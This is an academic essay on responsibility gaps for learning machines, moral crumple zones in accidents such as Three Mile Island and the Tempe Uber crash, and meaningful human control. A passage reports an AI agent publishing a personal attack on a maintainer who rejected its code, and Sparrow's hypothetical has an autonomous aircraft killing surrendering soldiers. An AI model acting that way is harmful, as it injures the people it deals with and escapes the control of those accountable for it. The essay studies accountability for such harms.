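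Put in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does in a particular case, or can foresee it.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. So nobody is to blame for the harm.

Matthias defends only the first two premises. He discusses the human side of the relationship but not the machine's. The conclusion also needs the third premise, which Robert Sparrow later argued for.

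The argument for the second premise is that programmers have lost control in stages. Someone who writes every instruction can find and fix every error. The programmer of an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, may not know in what order it will apply the rules, but she can still read and correct them. A neural network contains numerical weights instead of readable rules, so she must test it to infer what it has learned. A system that uses reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, may continue to learn while in use. Matthias describes a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts, whose control system has to adapt when a conference fills the 34th floor for a week. It can adapt only by trying things out, so some errors are unavoidable, and one of them may make an executive wait half an hour and miss a meeting.

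Matthias does not think a human supervisor would solve the problem. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in images of cells, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were there to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the system.

The lender's bad weekend involved no learning, so a better example would be a credit system that retrains itself every night on customers' spending and repayments. Over a month, it learns to cut the credit limits of people who have recently paid for a funeral. Nobody at the lender or the vendor chose this rule, and it appears nowhere in the code.

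Da Silva describes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's test for whether such a case is a responsibility gap. The case must meet three conditions: something with only minimal agency did the harm, which excludes floods and landslides; no one is responsible for it; and a human being who did the same thing would have been responsible. The funeral rule meets the third condition, because an analyst who deliberately cut the credit of the recently bereaved would deserve blame. The dispute is about whether anyone is responsible for the harm the rule did.

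### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the argument about weapons. In his example, a pilotless aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

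The programmer is to blame if she was negligent. But she may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case they accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that she neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming her to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer took a risk when he sent the aircraft out, as officers do when they fire artillery knowing that some shells will miss. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders influence but do not determine what those weapons do.

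The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it makes sense to blame something only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering we can take seriously. Docking a robot's wages or damaging its parts would be punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the robot on learning it was innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, so there would be no point in sending it to die in place of soldiers.

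Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, since a just war requires that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths. He also considers the lender's solution of assigning responsibility to one person. An army could make the commander answer for whatever the weapon does, but it would then sometimes punish him for acts he could not control. Sparrow thinks we must be unfair either to the victims or to the commander.

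### Five gaps and what a name can do about them

Matthias and Sparrow are both concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the gap in blame as one of four and think gaps can also occur with systems that do not learn. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, describes another gap, which occurs when people want retribution but no one deserves it.

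| Gap | What goes wrong | Example | Would naming a person close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone involved has a valid excuse | A car with automated driving causes an avoidable crash that no individual could predict or prevent | No |
| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own decisions | A doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Rarely |
| Public accountability | Public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens | A government relies on a private firm's system | Largely, if she can get the facts |
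| Active responsibility | People overlook their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it | Engineers look only at the technical benefits | For her, but not for the others |
| Retribution | People want to punish someone, but nobody deserves it | A robot kills someone and the family looks for a culprit | No, though it gives them a target |

Naming one person helps most with the public accountability gap, which exists partly because outsiders don't know whom to summon. The lender is not a public body, but its regulator and customers have a similar problem. Naming helps much less with moral accountability. The patient wants reasons from the doctor in front of her, and knowing that someone at head office holds a title is little comfort. Naming one person may also make that person attentive to harm but lead everyone else to conclude that preventing it is now the named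 person's job.

Appointing a named person cannot by itself close the culpability gap, though any new powers and information that come with the appointment might. Da Silva similarly argues that rules requiring explainable systems could improve public accountability without closing the culpability gap.

Danaher considers the retribution gap harder to close than the gaps in legal liability others had discussed. That seems plausible, because an insurer can pay damages for someone who did nothing wrong, but nobody can deserve punishment on another's behalf. When people can't find anyone who deserves punishment, they may attack whatever is available. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

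### Foreseeing a kind of harm

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that Matthias and Sparrow require too much control for responsibility. In its main example, a man with epilepsy knows that he could have a seizure at the wheel. He drives anyway, has one, and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure and had not known it was minutes away. He is still responsible, because he knew the risk, could weigh it, and chose to drive. The chapter puts the owner of a self-driving car in the same position. She cannot predict which accident will happen, but the possible kinds are limited, and she knows them or ought to.

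Matthias anticipated part of this. He granted that we can predict learning machines statistically, but thought this did not help, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, there is no guarantee that a given lift will not err. This reply is weak because we do not require a guarantee before we blame the driver, whose risk was also only a probability.

The chapter's principle that people who take a risk accept responsibility for the result goes too far in the other direction, however. We blame the driver because the risk was unreasonable, not merely because he foresaw it. If he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had cleared him to drive, most of us would feel sorry for him. Every motorist can foresee hitting a cyclist, but one who hits a cyclist purely through bad luck is not to blame. The principle is more convincing as a rule for who should pay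 than as a rule for whom to blame.

So the second premise doesn't excuse a careless lender. Anyone who lets a system retrain itself on customers' spending can foresee that it may learn to treat some group of them badly. If the head of lending approved this without any check on what the system was learning, the fact that nobody could have predicted the funeral rule doesn't excuse her. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap where the consequences were unforeseeable. I think it also leaves room for one where the kind of harm was foreseeable but everyone took reasonable care.

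### The decision to deploy

Critics can similarly argue that although nobody controls each lift or each credit limit, somebody controlled the decision to install the system. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without advertising their dangers, but he considers this a separate matter. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose, since fixed programs cannot cope with tasks like traffic control or planetary exploration. Even if that is true of those tasks, it is a poor excuse for a lender, because lenders set credit limits for decades without systems that retrained themselves overnight, and a lender that wants such a system can restrict how much it may change at a time. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which also directs attention to the people who decide.

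Sparrow has a better answer, but it covers fewer machines. He thinks that if a weapon acts on its own reasons, the decision to deploy it no longer settles who is responsible for what it does. He accepts that the weapons of his day were still comparable to artillery. A credit model that finds patterns in repayments has no ends of its own either, so by his reasoning the people who deployed it remain responsible.

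Both sides use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow thinks that children have enough autonomy to act outside their commander's control, but not enough to be responsible themselves, so when they kill civilians nobody is responsible for the deaths. The handbook chapter argues instead that we would blame the officer who gave the child a weapon. That seems right, but it may prove little about machines. We may blame the officer so readily because sending a child to war is a grave wrong before anyone fires a shot, whereas installing a credit system is not wrong in itself.

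Even when responsibility depends on the decision to deploy, the named person may not have made that decision. If the committee approved nightly retraining two years before the head of lending started, she becomes responsible on that basis only once she knows enough to question the arrangement, has the power to change it, and lets it continue.

### Blaming the machine

Few people dispute the third premise about existing machines. The handbook chapter agrees with Sparrow that blame requires something that punishment or disapproval can affect, but is less certain about future machines. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that do the same work, and questions whether it is still nonsense to suppose that a machine could feel pain. The chapter adds that even a machine in pain might not be responsible, since dogs feel pain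 and we do not hold them responsible for knocking over a vase.

One could also set aside the question of minds and hold machines responsible in a purely legal sense. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for this. Such responsibility might be useful if a machine held assets from which it could pay, but a credit model has none, so a customer of the lender would gain nothing from a judgment against it.

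### Whether a gap would matter

Some critics accept that gaps occur but doubt that they are new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn. Ann-Katrien Oimann, speaking at FAU's *Beyond Responsibility* workshop in Erlangen in April 2026, traced much of the apparent novelty to old philosophical disputes about the basis of responsibility. The ferry disaster of 1987 supports their view. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that opaque systems worsen the problem by making it harder to show that any individual intended, foresaw or controlled a harm.

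The handbook chapter also gives reasons to doubt that a gap would be a moral tragedy. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent a repetition, but an engineer may be able to repair an algorithm that ignores women's job applications without being punished. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral also does. Sparrow would reply that a family does not learn from a funeral who was responsible for the death or what that person's reasons were. The point about repairs also has a weakness, because somebody must have a reason to make them, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect people to take less care if they can always escape blame.

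In 2022 Danaher went further and argued that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and making them is a burden. Handing such a choice to a machine could relieve people of that burden, provided we accept that nobody is to blame for the result. A doctor with one bed and two patients might find this attractive. The argument does not help the lender, since deciding whether to cut a widow's credit because she paid for a funeral is not a tragic choice.

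*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the way we came to have the intuitions behind our desire for retribution gives us no reason to trust them. If the argument succeeds, a lender still has to deal with public anger after a failure, but it does not owe the public a culprit.

### Too many people instead of none

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), agrees that there is a problem, but he thinks it is that too many people are responsible, not that there is a gap. By "responsible" he means morally answerable, and he proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it.

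His main case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. He owes the parents an answer because he caused the death and because everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. The answer can be as short as saying that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Shrugging and calling it bad luck would disrespect the family, which would be a further harm.

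Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on does not disappear. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver who was supposed to keep people safe but did not must do the next best thing. Others disagree, including the philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks the driver is not answerable because the accident does not reflect his judgment. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of such cases and does not claim to have proved it.

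When an autonomous lorry hits a pedestrian, many people could be in the driver's position, including the engineers, the testers, the compliance officers, the designers of the warning display and the user. All of them could owe the pedestrian's family an answer without any of them being at fault. This does not refute Matthias's claim about blame, but it undermines a broader reading of his argument. He began by defining responsibility as either owing an explanation or being a fitting target of reactions like resentment, and a lack of control removes only the second.

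When many people are responsible, there is good reason to name one person who must answer. A customer who lost her credit after a funeral should not have to collect partial explanations from a vendor, a data team and a committee. But the head of lending may not meet Kiener's condition for responsibility. Although her post obliges her to guard against such harms, she did not cause this one if she inherited the system and has not yet had time to affect it. Kiener's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so she may still owe an answer because of her post, or because she voluntarily takes responsibility.

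### Whether accountability can be impossible

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim than Matthias did. They argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible because they contain nobody who could explain what happened, submit to judgment and face consequences. They call this constitutive unaccountability.

The researchers first coded 15 papers, then reanalysed 27 interviews they had conducted for a broader project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a sociotechnical one. The researchers found them through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and the interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the team resolved disagreements by discussion. They identified nine categories of unaccountability, such as diffusion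 across organisations, opacity and commercial pressure, and divided these into 20 themes, each with a diagnostic question.

The researchers illustrated the questions by applying them to OpenClaw, an open-source software agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Using three public sources, the researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions.

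The interviews showed what practitioners find difficult or have never thought about. Only the interviews revealed that people who build AI systems are often unaware of the standards that apply to them. But interviews cannot establish that it is impossible for a machine to be accountable. For that, the paper relies on the conceptual argument that machines lack the capacities accountability requires. This is the third premise, and it excludes machines from being accountable but does not exclude any human.

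Nguyen and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They place the conditions on a continuum and call accountability conceptually unachievable only at one end. New rules or incentives would overcome most of the other conditions, and an organisation may be able to remedy internal diffusion by allocating responsibility clearly and tracking who does what.

The count of 17 is also less striking than it looks. Three of the questions ask whether the AI agent is a legal person, resembles a natural person, and can understand consequences. Even a simple device such as a pocket calculator would fail all three. The agent also had an operator, so there was a responsible person, although nobody could identify them for over a week.

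The paper's theme of nominal responsibility, where the person formally responsible has no authority to intervene, is the closest to the head of lending's situation. Only six of the 563 passages support it, three from the literature and three from the interviews, the fewest for any of the 20 themes. So the study doesn't show how common such appointments are. Nguyen and colleagues also list credit scoring among the areas where their questions still need testing.

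### What remains for the head of lending

There was probably no responsibility gap on the weekend of the faulty feed. Bad data is a foreseeable kind of problem, and machine learning doesn't explain any difficulty in finding someone whose wrongdoing was serious enough to match the harm.

The funeral rule can leave a real responsibility gap. The head of lending may have insisted on limits to how much the system could change overnight, had a team compare its decisions across groups of customers, and read the team's reports. If the rule still got past checks that any competent lender would have trusted, and neither the vendor nor the data team was careless, then nobody is to blame for something that would have been disgraceful if an analyst had done it. Naming her as accountable for the system cannot close this culpability gap. She can still owe the customers an explanation, and she can give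 them one if she can get the facts from the vendor.

The gap lasts only while nobody has had reason to know of the harm. Once the first complaint reaches her and she understands what the system has learned, she can foresee more harm. She is to blame if she has the power to stop it and customers are still losing credit after funerals a month later.

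## Blame that falls on the nearest human: the moral crumple zone

When a machine does harm and nobody clearly deserves the blame, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over what the system did, which protects the technology at the expense of its nearest operator.

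Unlike most scapegoating, a moral crumple zone can form without anyone trying to divert blame, simply because of how people and machines divide the work. One of Elish's examples is the certification of autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the human pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot takes over and crashes, the autopilot has met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

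A moral crumple zone also differs from ordinary operator error. A pilot with accurate instruments and working controls who carelessly lands on the wrong runway has made an ordinary error, and it is fair to blame him. Someone in a moral crumple zone may have made a mistake too, but other people's decisions made the mistake likely or hid the better option. Jerome Lederer, a leader in aviation accident investigation, argued in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He wanted investigators to use narrower categories, such as errors caused by the aircraft's design. To tell an ordinary error from a moral crumple zone, we have to ask what the operator could know and do at each moment.

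### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The plant shut itself down, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup water could not get through because workers had left some valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed the position of those valves.

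The operators knew from the alarms that something was wrong, but not what. They had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

So the operators lacked the information they needed to improve the situation, though they could still make it worse. The plant's managers had known more, and for longer. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and they had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

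Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems and recommended paying more attention to how operators and machines interact. But it also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. The instrument panel misled the operators, so that claim is true only if the panel isn't counted as faulty equipment.

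### Air France 447

In 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. About an hour and a half into the flight, ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots, probably in a panic, pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose. A synthetic voice warned of a stall.

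Lowering the nose to recover from a stall is a basic principle of flying. At this point the pilots had the information, the controls and enough time to recover, and Elish accepts that they should have been able to. On these facts alone, the crash would be close to ordinary operator error, although the two junior pilots had spent most of their hours monitoring highly automated aircraft and had little practice at flying without automation.

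Their situation then became much harder to understand. The angle at which the wings met the air should have been about 3 degrees, and the aircraft stalls at about 10. It rose to 23 degrees and eventually to 41. One pilot was pushing his stick forward while the other pulled back, and the controls gave neither of them any sign of what the other was doing. At 41 degrees the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it made the reading valid again and brought the warning back, while the fatal action of holding the nose up kept it silent. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

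Airbus already knew that the tubes on this model could ice up and had started replacing them, but had not yet reached this aircraft. The official French report described a combination of causes, including the feedback the pilots received and their training. American news coverage focused on the pilots. This case supports Elish less well than Three Mile Island does, because the pilots had what they needed during the first minute. It better supports the narrower claim that "the pilots lost control" is a poor summary of an accident in which the alarm encouraged the wrong response.

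Some accidents do not produce a moral crumple zone. In a 1986 headline about the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the New York Times attributed a death to a "computer mistake". Elish gives two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. They could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who reported pain. The overdoses also came to light slowly, so investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about them. The nearest human seems most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, because people then want an explanation before anyone has had time to find one.

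### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning fault, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

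| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her | Looking down |
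| 1.2 | Classification changes to "bicycle", directly ahead; a one-second block on braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Block on braking continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The system had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's trainers taught safety drivers to watch for them and rehearsed the situation with motorised dummies.

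Uber had designed its system to delay any emergency braking by one second, so that a false alarm would not make the car brake violently. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the system would not brake hard merely to soften the impact. Uber also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but independent tests in Britain also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down considerably before hitting it.

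The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, which Uber's rules prohibited. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the tablet Uber had installed to record the system's behaviour, but its data showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking, and would probably have avoided her or reduced the force of the impact.

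Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to a single driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people per car. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. A camera filmed the drivers. Supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, but they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of the driver who was later involved in the crash.

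The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against inattention as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a newspaper that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, but they charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

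### When the operator is also at fault

Elish used the Tempe crash as a likely example of a moral crumple zone, but she wrote when it was still unclear whether the driver had been looking at her phone or at Uber's tablet. Critics can now cite the phone records to argue that the driver was not an innocent person who absorbed the blame for a machine. The driver watched television even though her main task was to watch the road and she had the training and the controls to do it.

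People become less vigilant as they get used to a reliable automated system, but this tendency, known as automation complacency, is only a partial defence of her. She had completed the same route 73 times, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. But the show started streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not merely drift during the trip. Her earlier trips may explain why the risk seemed small to her, but she still chose to take it.

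A better reply is that the driver was to blame, but others may have been too. Herzberg would probably have lived if the driver had been watching the road, and probably also if Uber had found a way to keep Volvo's braking active. Uber did find a way after the crash, by changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo on which braking commands should take priority. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, one person's full responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's, so the driver and the people who accepted the loss of that braking could each have a degree of responsibility of 1. A forum that finds the driver at fault therefore still has reason to examine what those people did.

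She was at fault for choosing not to watch the road, but not for the decision to rely on one human as the main safeguard against software that couldn't recognise a jaywalker. Uber had already caught 18 drivers using their phones, so it had good reason to expect that some drivers would not be watching.

However, the crash also counts against part of Elish's thesis. The driver took all the criminal blame, but this did not protect the technology from scrutiny. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company kept its test cars off public roads everywhere for nine months. Before resuming, it put a second person back in each car, removed the one-second block on braking, changed the software to account for jaywalkers and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. A criminal court decides whether the defendant committed an offence, not how to make test cars safer, so examining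 the whole system took a different forum, one with no power to punish anyone.

### How people divide the blame

Famous accidents are a biased sample, and headlines are an unreliable guide to what readers think, but experiments can vary one feature of a story while holding the rest constant. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised submission to a 2026 conference, describes two online experiments about an automated system that ranks hospital patients by urgency. In every version, the system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

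The first experiment had 260 participants and varied the nurse's role. In one version the nurse had to authorise each decision, in another the nurse stepped in only when necessary, and in the third the system ran without human involvement. Participants rated the nurse about the same in the first two versions, even though someone who approves every decision has more opportunities to catch an error than someone who steps in only occasionally. Ratings differed greatly only in the third version, with an effect size (Cohen's d) above 1.39, where 0.8 is conventionally large.

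The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied the quality of the system's design. The well-designed version met the two requirements of a philosophical account of meaningful human control: it responded to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood its abilities and limits. Poor design raised the ratings for the IT staff and the board but had no detectable effect on those for the nurse.

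This result supports only part of Elish's thesis. People who learn about a bad design do blame the people behind it, so the operator does not take all the blame. But the effects were fairly small. Design accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and about 3% in ratings of the board, once the other factors were set aside. Participants also did not blame the nurse any less for working with a system that nobody understands, though this presumably makes its mistakes harder to notice and should count as an excuse.

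The experiments also gave participants information that the public often lacks, since everyone read about the designers and the board in the same short story as the nurse. After Three Mile Island, one news agency's report opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Anyone who stopped reading halfway would not have known to blame the designers, so real accidents may produce stronger crumple zones than the experiments suggest. On the other hand, the participants were judging a fictional death on a screen, and nobody's career depended on their answers.

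### A test of control against blame

To decide whether someone is a moral crumple zone, we can compare their share of the control with their share of the blame. Neither divides into percentages that add up to 100, so we have to compare them item by item. We can list everything the forum blames the person for and ask whether they could have known about each item and changed it, with the information, authority and time available. If they couldn't, they are being blamed for something they didn't control.

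The comparison alone is not enough, because even when a person deserves every item on the list, blaming them can end the investigation. So we should also ask whether anyone goes on to examine the rest of the system. Drawing on decades of research into disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components interact. Replacing an operator does not remove that danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* also argues that many current approaches to AI safety shift responsibility onto front-line developers and users.

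In a clear moral crumple zone, people are blamed for more than they controlled, and blaming them ends the inquiry. The operators at Three Mile Island meet the first condition, since they could not have known how little water there was. Blaming them ended the inquiry for many newspaper readers, but the presidential commission also examined the control room and the management. Elish's concept therefore describes public opinion after an accident better than it describes a thorough official investigation. She acknowledges that her subject is cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she expects those perceptions to influence courts and official reports.

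It is fair to blame the driver in Tempe for not watching the road, but not for the death as a whole. She is at most a partial crumple zone, because the NTSB also investigated the rest of the system.

### The analyst

Suppose that after the weekend of the faulty feed, the lender announces that "a human reviewer failed to identify the errors". At 400 cases a day, the analyst could have stopped at most 800 of the 12,000 wrongful cuts, or about 7%, even if she had worked both days and every case in her queue had been a wrongful cut. She could not have stopped any if the system flagged none of them. Blaming her for the other 11,200 would mean blaming her for cuts she had no way to stop.

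But she might have had another kind of control. If 100 of Saturday's 400 cases showed the same strange pattern and she approved them without reading them, she is to blame for the harm to those customers. She may also be to blame for not raising an alarm that could have spared many others, if the lender had given her someone to call at the weekend who could have stopped the system.

Suppose the lender then dismisses her, hires a more careful analyst and restarts the feed without adding a check on its data. She is then a moral crumple zone, even if she approved those 100 cases without reading them. The lender has blamed a large failure on her small but real fault, and the next faulty feed will do the same damage.

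### The head of lending

Elish wrote about the people nearest to the machine, and a senior named individual is usually far from it. But her account of aviation includes someone the law designates in advance. American federal regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of an aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. The rule stayed the same for decades while computers took over more of the flying. As Elish describes it, control became distributed while responsibility stayed with the pilot. An organisation can create the same mismatch if it automates its decisions and keeps the same manager named as accountable for them.

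Requiring a person's approval can have a similar effect. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automated lane change by using the turn signal. The driver would then have authorised every lane change, whether or not they had checked that the lane was clear. A head of lending who signs off every new version of a credit system is in much the same position if she cannot test it.

Senior managers do have more time to act than operators. The pilots of Air France 447 had about four minutes, and an attentive driver in Tempe would have had a few seconds. Uber's managers had about five months between removing the second person from the cars and the crash. A manager can use that time to ask questions, commission tests or refuse to continue. For the head of lending, the comparison therefore has to cover what she could have found out and changed in the preceding months by using the powers of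 her post. Showing that she was asleep when the feed changed is not enough. Otherwise, any manager who avoided learning about the system could claim to be its victim.

Suppose the lender's head of lending had the budget for weekend monitoring and spent it on advertising. She had the relevant control, so blaming her for the lack of monitoring is fair. Suppose instead that she asked for that budget twice and the chief executive refused both times, but the board still dismisses her for failing to monitor the feed. She is then blamed for more than she controlled, and if her departure also ends the inquiry, she is a moral crumple zone. It makes little difference that she accepted the post voluntarily. That may justify requiring her to explain the failure, and perhaps making her forfeit a bonus, but it did not give her the power to hire anyone.

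In the third version, she had the budget and neglected the monitoring, so the board is right to blame her. It dismisses her and announces that it has "taken decisive action". Nobody asks why a single altered feed could cut 12,000 limits without a person confirming any of them, or whether the vendor's model should have rejected the faulty values. Because she deserves the blame, she is not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. But her dismissal protects the system from scrutiny as well as an innocent person's would, and perhaps better, because nobody has a reason to reopen the case on her behalf.

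## Seeing and shaping: the knowledge and control one person needs

The board could fairly blame the head of lending for the missing weekend monitoring because she could have paid for it and did not. Most cases are less clear. A manager nearly always has some knowledge of a system and some control over it, so we need to say how much of each is enough. The most developed answer comes from a debate about weapons. By the mid-2010s many governments and campaigners agreed that weapons which choose their own targets should stay under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase required of an engineer or an officer. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one, and *In the loop, out of sync* used it to define the well-designed version of its hospital system.

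### Tracking and tracing

They started from a theory of responsibility for everyday actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would usually make her act differently. A man with agoraphobia fails this condition if he sees someone hurt in the street, knows he should help, and cannot make himself go outside. Second, the process must be her own, meaning she accepts that others may judge her for what it produces. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, cannot blame the coin for the result, because she chose to rely on it.

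Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process beyond one person's mind to include the machines she acts through. Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the people and machines together to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it would have misclassified a husky in the snow.

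The lender's system failed in a similar way. The lender's reason for cutting a limit is that the customer has become less likely to repay. On the weekend of the faulty feed, the system cut limits because the data had changed, even though the customers' finances had not. Months of good results could not have ruled this out, because tracking concerns what the system would do in different circumstances.

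The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do, or be in a position to, and also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, since they assume that officers will decide when it is safe to use. The officers accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they have had too little training.

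Appointing a named individual can easily produce the same split. The vendor's engineers may know that their model accepts absurd values without flagging them. The head of lending knows from her appointment that people will hold her to account, but she learns nothing from it about the model.

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons the system should follow. They could be a designer's, a legislator's or a user's. A credit system could therefore be under meaningful human control but not *her* control, if it faithfully carries out the vendor's policy and someone at the vendor meets both parts of the tracing condition. An organisation that wants to name her as the accountable person has to show that she meets both parts herself.

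The theory does allow her to have control from a distance, because responsibility can go back to an earlier choice, as it does for the driver with epilepsy. Van den Hoven had earlier argued something similar about airline pilots and collision-avoidance systems. Before a pilot enters the cockpit, he has to check, or have someone check for him, that it will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and the system later leaves him no way to avoid a collision, he may be responsible for the collision. If he did check but an engineer or inspector had failed him, they may be responsible instead. The head of lending has to make the equivalent check before she accepts the post.

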